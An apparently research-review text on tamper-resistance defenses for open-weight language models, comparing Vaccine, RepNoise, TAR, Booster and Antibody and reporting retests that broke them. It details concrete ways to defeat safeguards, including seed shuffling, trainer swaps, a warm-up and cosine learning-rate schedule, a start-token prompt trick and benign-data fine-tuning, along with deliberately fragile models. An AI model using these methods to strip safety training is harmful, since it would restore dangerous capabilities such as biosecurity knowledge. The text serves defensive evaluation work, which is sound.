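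After these attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. But TAR also made the model less safe before any attack, when it complied with 31.4% of the requests, more than twice the original model's 14.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of the requests after the attacks, but it was based on Llama-2-7B, and the team didn't test an undefended version of that model for comparison, so the figure doesn't show how much RepNoise helped.

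### Booster's penalty

Booster simulates only one step of an attack, and it penalizes the fall in harmful loss that this step causes. If w stands for the model's weights, f for its loss on safety examples and h for its loss on harmful answers, Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖)]

where g is the gradient of h at w. An attacker who wants to lower h moves the weights against g. Dividing g by its length ‖g‖ makes this simulated step exactly α long, however steep the loss is. The bracket contains the harmful loss before the step minus the loss after it, and λ determines how heavily this difference counts.

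For a small α, a first-order expansion shows what the penalty does. The change in h is approximately the gradient multiplied by the step:

h(w − αg/‖g‖) ≈ h(w) − α(g · g)/‖g‖ = h(w) − α‖g‖

The fall in harmful loss is therefore about α‖g‖, and the whole penalty is about λα‖g‖, or roughly half the length of the harmful gradient at the default values of λ = 5 and α = 0.1. Booster is designed to find weights at which the model refuses harmful requests and the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that an attack starts slowly. Huang and colleagues note that earlier work had used a similar gradient penalty to make models generalize better.

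The penalty depends on the gradient at the weights that Booster produces. That gradient can be small at first and still grow once an attack moves the weights. TAR's inner loop at least samples the first 64 steps of such an attack.

Each training step needs three passes through the model, forward and backward:

1. The first computes the gradient of f on a batch of safety examples.
2. The second computes the gradient of h on a batch of harmful examples.
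3. The third computes the gradient of h on the same harmful batch after the simulated step.

The update then combines the first gradient with λ times the difference between the two harmful gradients. It leaves out a second-order term that would take a lot of computation. For small α this matters little, because that difference already approximates the gradient of α‖g‖. Safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster, compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

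Before the attack, Booster leaves harmful answers more likely than ordinary safety training does. Over 10,000 steps, ordinary safety training raised the loss on harmful answers from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. During the attack, the harmful loss of the undefended model, which had only ordinary safety training, fell quickly and ended below the Booster model's. Huang and colleagues also tried raising the harmful loss after the simulated step, as in a simple version of TAR, but training became unstable and the model could end up answering every prompt with a single repeated word.

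### Booster's results

The default attack fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful and the rest from SST2, a sentiment-classification task. It ran for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of ten, which amounted to 2,000 weight updates and 2,000 exposures to harmful examples. Safety training used 5,000 safety examples and, for Booster, 5,000 harmful ones. Both safety training and the attack used LoRA.

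Huang and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and the share of harmful examples:

| Examples | p | Harmful exposures | Updates | HS, control (%) | HS, Vaccine (%) | HS, RepNoise (%) | HS, Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 12.1 | 20.7 | 4.8 |
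| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 14.2 |
| 1,500 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 50.9 |

In the default attack, Booster cut the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3, while accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at about 93%. Its reduction in harmful score peaked at 43.8 points with 1,500 fine-tuning examples and fell to 24.4 points with 2,500, when half of its answers were unsafe.

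In the range of 1,500 to 2,500 examples, Booster roughly doubled the data the attack needed to reach a given level of harmfulness. Booster with 2,000 examples scored almost the same as the control with 1,000, and interpolating between the control's results gives a similar ratio for Booster at 1,500 and 2,500. This helps a service that limits the size of uploads, but an attacker with an open-weight model can use more data.

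The results varied by task and model. On news classification, Booster reduced the score from 30.7 to 7.1. In a longer attack using general instruction data from AlpacaEval, with 7,000 harmful exposures (700 examples at p = 0.1 for 100 epochs), the score was only slightly lower with Booster, at 36.7 compared with 40.7 for the control. On the sentiment task, Booster lowered the score from 64.3 to 11.2 with Google's Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 with Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. *Booster* compares the objectives of the two methods but does not include TAR in its experiments.

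Booster's results depended heavily on its settings. Increasing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score to 72.4, far above the control's. The larger simulated step was apparently too long for the first-order approximation to hold. Under that approximation, λ and α matter only through their product, but the run that scored 72.4 had a product of 2.5, while λ = 20 with α = 0.1, a product of 2, scored 5.2. Booster also needed enough harmful data for its own training. With 50 harmful examples it scored 5.1, but with 20 it scored 54.0, worse than no defense.

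### Why Vaccine looked useful again

In the August sweep, Vaccine showed almost no benefit at learning rates of 1e-5 and above. A month later, in *Booster*, it beat the control in every SST2 attack that included harmful data, by as much as 10.3 points with Llama2-7B and by 19.3 with Gemma2-9B. These results are compatible because the earlier default attack was much stronger, with ten times as many harmful exposures as *Booster*'s and ten times the learning rate.

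The difference in learning rate isn't needed to explain the change. Both papers attacked Llama2-7B at 1e-5 with GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, as the user's task:

| GSM8K at 1e-5, 20 epochs | Harmful exposures | HS, control (%) | HS, Vaccine (%) | HS, RepNoise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Booster*: 1,000 examples, p = 0.1 | 2,000 | 23.2 | 10.5 | 23.8 |
| *Antidote*: 5,000 examples, p = 0.2 | 20,000 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 |

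The figures for *Booster* come from its appendix. Its main text gives lower figures for what should be the same attack, and its main-text figures for the control and RepNoise match the appendix's results at p = 0.05.

Vaccine more than halved the harmful score in the smaller attack and made no detectable difference in the larger one. A defense that only slows an attack would produce this pattern. With 2,000 exposures, the control was still becoming more harmful, so a modest delay lowered the score noticeably. By 20,000 exposures, both models had probably reached the ceiling. The SST2 results also fit this explanation. Between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, Vaccine's scores match those of a control trained on roughly 11 to 18% less data, and at 2,500 examples its advantage had shrunk to 1.5 points.

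The undefended model in *Booster* also began with much better safety training than the one in *Antidote*. It scored 1.3 after harmless fine-tuning, whereas the *Antidote* model was probably giving unsafe answers to about half of the prompts before the attack. Huang and colleagues also tuned Vaccine's strength for *Booster*, trying five values. These changes could have helped Vaccine too, and the published results can't separate their effects from that of the smaller attack.

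RepNoise looked barely useful even in the milder test. It beat the control by 1.6 points in the default attack but did 8.4 points worse on Qwen2-7B. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because *Booster* reports two results for what appears to be the same Booster model and attack: 8.3 in the main comparison and 4.0 in the test of how much harmful data Booster needs.

Huang and colleagues varied the amount of data, the proportion that was harmful, the task and the model, but kept the attack's learning rate at 1e-5. Their experiments therefore did not show whether Booster's large lead would hold at the higher rates at which Vaccine and RepNoise had already failed. Huang later co-authored *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes defenses that vaccinate a model in advance as fragile.

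## December 2024: the same attacks repeated with other seeds, trainers and schedules

The August sweep had defeated Vaccine and RepNoise with higher learning rates and more harmful data. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues from Princeton University and Google released *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which showed that an attacker may need neither. The team took the RepNoise and TAR models that the methods' developers had published and repeated attacks that those developers had reported as failures. Several of the attacks succeeded after small changes to the order of the training data, the program that ran the training, or the way the learning rate rose and fell. Most of the attacks stayed within the learning rates and training lengths that the original papers claimed the methods could withstand, and the team consulted both groups of developers to confirm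 that it had reimplemented their work correctly.

### RepNoise with shuffled data

The published RepNoise model is a modified Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its developers had attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, at learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5. Each attack made one pass through the data in batches of four, for a total of 250 or 2,500 weight updates. The developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of the harmful test questions after training on 10,000 examples.

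The original code presented the examples in the same order every time, and during testing it always chose the model's most likely next token. Repeating an attack therefore gave the same result, so it could not show whether that result was typical. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, left the other settings alone, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the shuffle).

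Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with shuffling off, and with shuffling on, those scores fell within the range of their five runs, so the developers had reported a real result. But at learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat did after the same attack. Qi and colleagues do not claim this for 3e-5.

### The worst run and the mean

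Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack leaves an immunized model with a harmful score of 10 four times out of five and a score of 80 the fifth time. The mean is 24, which looks like a good defense if the undefended control scores 80. But someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't have to accept an average result. He can try a few harmful prompts on each attacked copy, delete the failures and keep the copy that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

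1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.2, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. The attempts also take little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that the larger attack on RepNoise takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which a single H100 processor can perform in minutes.

The mean still helps estimate average-case safety, because a customer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards trains it once and doesn't search for the most harmful seed. A company that sells fine-tuning may also notice a customer who uploads the same harmful data ten times. If a deliberate attacker has an open-weight model, however, the worst run is a better estimate of the model he will end up with.

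The worst result tends to get worse as runs are added, so a fair comparison gives the undefended control as many runs as the defended model, as the retest did. A single successful run is strong evidence against a claim of security, but five runs can miss a rare success. If each run succeeds with probability q = 0.1, all five fail 59% of the time, so five failures are only weak evidence that a defense is secure.

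### A standard trainer

A trainer is the program that feeds examples to a model, computes the loss and updates the weights. The developers of RepNoise and TAR had each written their own. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the SFT Trainer, one of Hugging Face's widely used open-source training tools. The attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and made the model as harmful as its undefended counterpart. The attacks on TAR also generally became more stable and more successful.

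The retest's appendix lists differences in the RepNoise comparison besides the trainer, which the main text treats as the only one. The original code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler that makes the examples in a batch the same length), while the new code computed it only on the answers. The new code also sampled the model's test answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. Training on questions and padding as well as harmful answers probably makes an attack weaker than training on the answers alone. The original attack may have had a bug, in which case the result is little evidence about Hugging Face's trainer in particular.

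Qi and colleagues found two further problems in RepNoise's data. Of the test items, 75.3% also appeared in the data for the defense and the attack. BeaverTails contains repeated prompts whose answers carry conflicting safety labels, and the original code relied on individual labels where a majority vote would have been more reliable. The team therefore built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between them or with RepNoise's training data. On these, the RepNoise model and the undefended one did not differ significantly after the attack. This makes it unlikely that the flawed data caused the defense's failure in the earlier runs.

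### TAR's original attacks, repeated

TAR was a harder target because its training had included simulated attacks. The retest focused on the biosecurity model and again used WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. Before any attack, the newer of two published TAR models scored 28.1% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 71.1% for the undefended Llama model.

Qi and colleagues repeated four of the original attacks on the restricted biology texts and designed a new one on the same texts. All five ran for 1,000 steps with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 2e-5, one of the rates TAR had simulated. With batches of 64, such an attack trains the model on 64,000 restricted texts, counting repeats, or between ten and eleven passes through a set of 6,046.

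The original TAR code was written to shuffle the data, but a library function could silently restore a fixed order or override the user's seed. Qi and colleagues avoided both problems by shuffling the dataset before the code loaded it. The right-hand column shows their results with the original trainer, using five seeds for each of the first three attacks.

| Attack on TAR's biosecurity model | Original result | Result of the retest |
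|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate, batches of 32 | No recovery | Best run above 60% |
| Constant learning rate, batches of 64 | About 45% | Best run above 60% |
| 30 steps of warm-up, then constant, batches of 64 | No recovery | Best run above 60%, but some runs fail |
| Constant learning rate, batches of 64, LoRA | Large recovery | Large recovery |
| 100 steps of warm-up, then cosine decay, batches of 64 | No such attack | Large recovery in every run |

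As with RepNoise, the original scores fell within the range of the new runs. But the best run of each attack recovered most of the gap between chance (25%) and the undefended score (71.1%). An accuracy of 60% recovers about three-quarters of that gap ((60 − 25) / (71.1 − 25) ≈ 0.76).

### A gentler schedule

The new attack differs from the third one in the table only in its learning-rate schedule. The older schedule raises the rate to 2e-5 over 30 steps and keeps it there. The new one takes 100 steps to reach the same peak and then lowers the rate gradually, following half a cosine wave:

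rate at step t = 1e-5 × [1 + cos(π(t − 100) / 900)], for t from 100 to 1,000

Under this schedule, the learning rate is 2e-5 at step 100, 1e-5 at step 550 and zero at step 1,000. Summed over the whole run, it comes to about half the total of the older schedule. By this rough measure, the attack that worked reliably was the weaker one. Both attacks used the same amount of computation, which Qi and colleagues put at 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

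They designed the schedule after examining the failed attacks. In the original attacks with a constant learning rate or a short warm-up, the loss shot up in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients caused oversized updates, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. The longer warm-up makes the early updates much smaller. At step 10, for example, the learning rate is 2e-6, compared with 6.7e-6 under the 30-step warm-up and 2e-5 with no warm-up. Most of the spike disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero.

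This is better evidence about how TAR works than a failed attack alone could provide, because the explanation predicted which change would break the defense. It also fits the revised TAR paper, where the attack at 2e-6 succeeded. TAR's simulated attacks ended at step 64. Under the new schedule, the rate at that step is still only 1.28e-5, so a real attack gets through the entire simulated period without reaching a rate that TAR had trained against. Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the decay together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

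With some schedules and seeds, training on the restricted biology texts also restored accuracy on WMDP's chemical and cybersecurity questions. Biology texts are unlikely to teach a model much about computer security, so TAR had probably left that knowledge in the weights and made it harder to reach.

### A different prompt, with no attack

Tamirisa and colleagues had published two TAR biosecurity models, which Qi and colleagues call v1 and v2. Some of the older model's hidden knowledge could be recovered without any fine-tuning. The usual WMDP procedure gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. Qi and colleagues also tried wrapping the question in Llama 3's chat format, adding the start-of-text marker that Llama models expect, and doing both.

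| Form of the prompt | Undefended (%) | TAR v1 (%) | TAR v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat format | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat format and start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

The start marker alone raised v1 from chance to 39.8%. With 1,273 biosecurity questions in the test, sampling error near chance is about 2.4 points either way, far less than the rise. Comparing letters also understated v1's accuracy. In the chat format, the model usually replied in sentences that didn't begin with a letter, which probably explains why even the undefended model scored lower there. When GPT-4o or human readers picked out the answers from the full replies, v1 scored above 45%.

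Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found a fault in v1's training. The retain set, the texts on which TAR is meant to preserve the model's behavior, contained many biology-related examples, so part of the training protected knowledge close to what the rest was meant to remove. The developers took these examples out for v2, which they released in October 2024, after the retesters had finished evaluating v1. V2's score stayed near chance however the retesters phrased the prompt. The developers also asked Qi and colleagues to report results for v2, and most of the retest's results are for that version, including all the attacks in the previous table.

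### The cost to ordinary use

Fixing the retain set made the damage to ordinary biology worse. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, which is low when each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, v1's had 5.0 and v2's had 16.4. Adding the start marker raised v2's perplexity to 91.6. When asked to define enzymes, v2 produced fragments of several languages and programming code. v2 may have done worse than v1 because its retain set no longer contained the biology examples, so less of the training protected harmless biology.

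The damage was not confined to biology:

| Test | Undefended | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH, harder mathematics (%) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH, reasoning (%) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers (%) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
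| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful compliance (%) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful compliance (%) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

These figures favor TAR, because Qi and colleagues tested each model with and without the start marker and kept the better result. With the marker, v2 solved none of the programming problems, and without it, its conversation score was 2.3.

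Tamirisa and colleagues had used MMLU to measure the loss of general ability. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do fairly well by ranking four letters even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. The other tests in the upper part of the table require whole answers. Some of the collapse in v2's GSM8K score may come from the model not following the required answer format, which would make a correct solution count as wrong. But the published examples show gibberish, which would be wrong under any scoring method.

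TAR also made the model more willing to help with other kinds of harm. On the last two tests, which contain general harmful requests mostly unrelated to biological weapons, v2 complied more often than the undefended model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training partly erased Llama's original refusal training, much as ordinary fine-tuning can. A developer who applied TAR to an open-weight model would therefore gain tamper resistance in one subject but weaken refusals in others, even for users who never fine-tune the model.

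### How TAR's claim changed

The first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. It assumed an attacker who could afford 1,000 to 5,000 steps and reported 28 test attacks. That is the claim that the retest examined. The revised paper claims less:

| Biosecurity results | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Up to 5,000 steps | Hundreds of steps |
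| Test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| TAR before attack (%) | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| TAR after attack, mean (%) | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Four other methods after attack, means (%) | 57.2 to 60.1 | 61.3 to 66.0 |

TAR's scores before attack in the two versions of the paper, 24.0% and 28.1%, exactly match those that Qi and colleagues measured for v1 and v2 with the bare question, so the revised paper almost certainly reports on the repaired model. The four other methods have the same scores before attack in both versions, which suggests that their models were the same, yet the revised attacks restored more of their knowledge on average, even with a default of only 500 steps. TAR's lead over the best of the four barely changed, from 25.9 points to 26.1.

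The revised paper uses a new model because the retain set was contaminated. Its claim about steps is smaller, most likely because attacks of only 1,000 steps, the low end of the original range, had succeeded in the retest. The revised paper cites the retest and thanks five of the retest's authors for discussions.

At 500 steps, the revised paper reports mean accuracies of about 25% for attacks with a constant learning rate or a 30-step warm-up at 2e-5, while the best runs of similar attacks exceeded 60% in the retest. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the retest attacks ran twice as long, and an occasional success can be hidden by a mean over three seeds or not occur in any of the three. In the revised paper, the schedule with repeated restarts, the closest to the cosine schedule, partly succeeded even at 500 steps.

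Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over a list of attacks, because the result depends on which attacks are on the list. Twenty of the original 28 attacks trained on the same biology dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which both teams found effective against TAR. An attacker would choose LoRA every time, but in the revised results, the two LoRA attacks raise the average over 26 attacks by only about three points compared with two attacks that achieved nothing.

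Tamirisa and colleagues expect future work to fix the weaknesses they concede in the revision. The original RepNoise paper had already warned that a high learning rate could defeat the method and that it might work only against data similar to its training data. Neither warning applies to the failures at learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, because the paper had reported success at those rates and the attacks used similar data.

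### What the attacker still pays

Qi and colleagues accept that methods like these "may still increase the costs to adversaries in some cases", and that later versions may do better, but they don't measure the increase. TAR adds at least some work, since v2 has to be attacked first, whereas the undefended Llama model answers 71.1% of the biosecurity questions as soon as someone downloads it. At 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, that attack should take less than an hour on the four H100s used in the retest. Before December 2024, an attacker might also have needed several failed runs to find a schedule that worked, but can now copy one from the paper.

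They also count a safeguard as progress if it only makes accidental removal less likely, provided its developers claim no more than that. It is doubtful that TAR offers even this benefit, because fine-tuning v2 on the harmless texts from its own retain set also restored most of its biosecurity score.

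## Fine-tuning on benign data, 2023 to 2026

Researchers knew before the immunization methods existed that fine-tuning on harmless data, like the texts that undid most of TAR's protection, could weaken a model's safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples in 2023, also reported that fine-tuning on benign datasets made models less safe in every case they evaluated. This matters to companies that sell fine-tuning because most of their customers presumably have no harmful data for a filter to remove.

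In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues disputed the 2023 finding. Clean data did not break their models' safety training on any of the three tasks they tried, and they proposed the weaker claim that the effect depends on the model and the dataset. Later work fits the weaker claim better. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 2025 research in which the damage varied with the choice of benign data, and as few as ten benign examples could cause it.

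"Benign" fine-tuning data can vary widely. An ordinary customer might upload movie-review sentences labeled by sentiment. A biology teacher might upload harmless text close to the subject a defense is meant to protect. A hostile customer might upload data that contain nothing harmful but were chosen to weaken refusals. Immunized models held up well against the first kind of data and badly against the other two.

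### Ordinary task data

Three of the papers led by Tiansheng Huang include a run with no harmful data (p = 0). All three runs trained Llama2-7B for 20 epochs on SST2, the sentiment task.

| Clean SST2 run | Examples | Learning rate | HS, control (%) | HS, Vaccine (%) | HS, RepNoise (%) | HS, Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | 1,000 | 1e-5 | 48.6 | 42.4 | not tested | not tested |
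| *Antidote* | 5,000 | 1e-4 | 52.3 | 44.8 | 42.4 | not tested |
| *Booster* | 1,000 | 1e-5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The *Antidote* run is the most interesting because its learning rate of 1e-4 defeated both defenses whenever the data included harmful examples. With 5% harmful examples (250 of 5,000), the control scored 76.7, Vaccine 80.2 and RepNoise 79.2. On clean data, Vaccine scored 7.5 points below the control and RepNoise 9.9 points below, more than sampling error alone would explain.

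The clean-run scores probably reflect where each model started, rather than an ability of the defenses to resist benign fine-tuning but not harmful fine-tuning. The control's 52.3 is almost the same as the 52.8 it scored on the mathematics task at a learning rate too low to teach it much. *Vaccine* provides more direct evidence. Its immunized model scored 43.8 before any user fine-tuning and 42.4 after the clean run, a difference of seven answers on 500 test prompts.

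If fine-tuning on clean SST2 data hardly affects safety, a model whose harmful score starts seven points lower will also finish about seven points lower, whether or not it can resist an attack. A resistant model's score would rise less once training started to push it toward harmful answers. In *Antidote*, adding 5% harmful data raised the control's score by 24.4 points, Vaccine's by 35.4 and RepNoise's by 36.8. All three probably reached the same ceiling, so the larger rises show that the immunized models lost their initial advantage, not that they were more fragile.

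A customer with clean data would therefore get a somewhat safer model from either method, but a customer with 250 harmful examples among 5,000 would get no benefit. But the result depends on how strong the training is. In *Vaccine*, with a tenth of the learning rate and a fifth of the data, the immunized model kept its lead when 5% of the examples were harmful (42.8 against 52.6). At 20%, the lead shrank to 3.4 points.

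RepNoise's clean SST2 score is harder to explain as a starting point. On the mathematics task in *Antidote*, RepNoise scored 52.5 at the lowest learning rate, level with the control and ten points worse than its clean SST2 score. Perhaps 20,000 harmful exposures erased an early lead even at that rate. Alternatively, SST2 training may have lowered the score by changing what the answers looked like.

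A result in *Vaccine*'s appendix is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Huang and colleagues took a pretrained Llama2-7B with no safety training and fine-tuned it on clean SST2 data. Its harmful score fell from 72.6 to 34.0, lower than the score of either safety-trained model. The correct answers in SST2 are single words, "positive" or "negative", and the model had learned to answer everything with a single word. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the moderation model classified as harmless. Replacing 2% of the data with harmful examples taught it to write full answers again, and its score rose to 73.4.

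Safety-trained models had already learned to answer in sentences, so the effect on them was probably smaller. But a low harmful score after SST2 training can still come from useless answers as well as refusals. A clean dataset with full-sentence answers would better test whether immunization protects the model when ordinary customers fine-tune it.

In *Booster*, the undefended control was already so safe after clean fine-tuning that a defense could improve almost nothing. The model defended with Booster gave six more unsafe answers per thousand than the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

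In the clean run, the control labeled 81.5% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 90.3% for RepNoise, 90.8% for Vaccine and 92.9% for Booster. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training had overfitted the control, so that it refused even harmless requests. Its accuracy rose to 91.7% when 5% of the data were harmful, which fits this explanation, since examples of compliance would make it refuse less. In the other two papers, Vaccine was less accurate than the control on clean data, by 1.6 points in *Vaccine* and 0.3 points in *Antidote*.

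### Harmless biology and TAR

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the newer TAR biosecurity model on Pile-Bio Retain, a collection of 42,426 biology texts from TAR's retain set. If TAR had removed the restricted knowledge, training on these texts should not have restored it.

The attack used the gentler schedule from the December 2024 retest and made about one and a half passes through the collection. With either the original trainer or the standard one, it raised the TAR model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 28.1% most of the way to the undefended model's 71.1%. The attack took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, nearly three times as many as the same schedule on the restricted texts, but this was at most a few hours on the team's four processors.

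Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has lost information, training it on data without that information should not bring it back. They conclude that TAR hid the information but left it in the weights.

Part of the recovery could be new learning, since some of the 42,426 retain texts, which cover harmless biology, might teach facts that help answer WMDP questions. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because with some settings and seeds, training on the retain texts also restored the model's accuracy on WMDP's chemical and cybersecurity questions, just as training on the restricted biology texts had.

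Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves tested attacks with only harmless texts, which left biosecurity accuracy at 24%. Those attacks ran for half as many steps and did not use the gentler schedule, so the two results are compatible. The results don't show how much of the recovery came from the choice of texts and how much from the schedule.

For a publisher of open-weight models, this failure is in some ways worse than the failure under fine-tuning on restricted texts. An attacker can easily get harmless biology texts, but has to know what to look for to find dangerous ones. A university that fine-tunes the model for a biology course could also restore the restricted knowledge by accident.

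### Data chosen to weaken safety

Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise on innocent-looking data that earlier research had found to weaken safety training. They used two sets of 100 examples, with no harmful questions or answers in either. They trained for 25 epochs at learning rates no higher than those RepNoise's developers had tested.

Fine-tuning on either set restored much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The team measured this on the harmful requests in BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, and repeated each experiment five times. The attacks needed between a third and a half as much computation as the developers' own attack with 10,000 harmful examples.

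The RepNoise paper said the method works by removing information about harmful representations. A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model to answer hundreds of different harmful questions, so the knowledge needed for those answers must have survived the defense. The result contradicts the paper's explanation of how the protection works, but not its claim of protection, which covered only data similar to RepNoise's training data.

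For each attack, the testers put the harmful questions into the same prompt format as the fine-tuning examples. A model may behave differently in a format it has just been trained on, so the damage might be smaller in other formats. An attacker can choose to use the training format, but an ordinary user of the finished model might not.

Qi and colleagues now recommend fine-tuning on unrelated data to check any claim that a method has removed knowledge. If the knowledge comes back, the method had not removed it, but a failure to come back doesn't prove removal, because the fine-tuning may have been too weak.

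### What a penalty on harmful examples leaves out

RepNoise, TAR and Booster all use harmful or restricted data to decide what to change in the model. Booster is the easiest to analyze. Its penalty is roughly λα‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the harmful loss at the weights the developer releases. Suppose that a customer then takes one step of plain gradient descent on benign data, with gradient b and learning rate η. The harmful loss changes by about

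−η(g · b)

and the size of this change can be at most η‖g‖‖b‖. So if Booster has made g small, a single small step on benign data can't lower the harmful loss by much either. At the starting point, the penalty does give some protection against all kinds of data.

The protection may not last, because the weights keep moving. Consider a toy model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and an invented harmful loss:

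h(x, y) = 2 − 0.1x − y²

The harmful loss h starts at 2, and its gradient points along x only. Booster's simulated step, with α = 0.1, therefore changes x from 0 to 0.1 and leaves y alone. The harmful loss falls only to 1.99, so there is almost nothing for the penalty to correct. If the customer's harmless task requires y = 1, fine-tuning moves y from 0 to 1 and the harmful loss falls from 2 to 1, a hundred times as much as in the simulated step. The fine-tuning data contains no harmful examples, but it moves the model in a direction that the simulated step did not test.

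Benign training can also weaken refusals more directly. Whether a model refuses depends on the probabilities it assigns to both the refusal and the harmful answer. Booster keeps the loss on refusals low during safety training, but its penalty doesn't measure that loss after a later update. Fine-tuning on harmless data could make refusals less likely while barely changing the loss on harmful answers.

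Not every benign dataset does damage. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary safety-trained model on SST2 alone, its loss on harmful answers rose slightly and its harmful score barely changed. SST2 doesn't move the weights in a direction that helps an attacker, so it is a poor test of whether Booster would withstand benign data that does.

Vaccine might have an advantage here because it uses no harmful data. Its disturbances go in whatever direction most increases the loss on the safety examples, so in principle it could protect against disturbances from any source, including benign fine-tuning. The clean SST2 runs can't show whether it does, since they hardly affected the model's safety.

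TAR simulates some training on harmless text, followed by restricted text, but only for 64 steps. Its retain loss may even make attacks with benign data easier, because it trains the model to keep its loss low on the retain texts. Fine-tuning on those texts therefore probably starts without the huge gradients that seem to have spoiled many attacks with restricted texts.

The same kind of simulation can also be used to make a model deliberately fragile. In January 2026, Bakman and colleagues trained models to pass safety tests and then fail after one update on 32 benign examples. The update cut one Llama model's rate of safe answers to a set of harmful requests from 95% to 9%, while the original Llama model stayed at 97% after the same update. The result shows that such a weakness is possible, but it does not suggest that immunization creates it, because the fragile models were trained to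 fail rather than immunized.

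## 2025 and 2026: Booster and its successors under stronger attacks

Booster beat Vaccine and RepNoise by a wide margin in 2024, but its developers kept the attack's learning rate at 1e-5. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested Booster against attacks with higher learning rates and attacks lasting up to 100 epochs, and its harmful score rose in both tests. Their proposed successor, also called Antibody, modifies Booster's safety training and then changes how the provider fine-tunes the model on the user's data. It withstood both tests better than Booster, but it too began to fail at a learning rate of 1e-4.

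### Epochs, learning rate and data

Nguyen and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest GSM8K math problems. The default attack ran for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, which gives 4,000 exposures to harmful examples. Averaged over three seeds, Booster scored 9.1 and the undefended control scored 23.9.

Booster's harmful score rose significantly as training increased from 10 epochs to 100 (2,000 to 20,000 exposures), while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Booster's score also rose rapidly with the learning rate, whereas Antibody's did not rise much until 1e-4. Nguyen and colleagues' graphs compare Booster with Antibody rather than with an undefended control, so they show that Booster gets weaker, but not whether it still beats having no defense.

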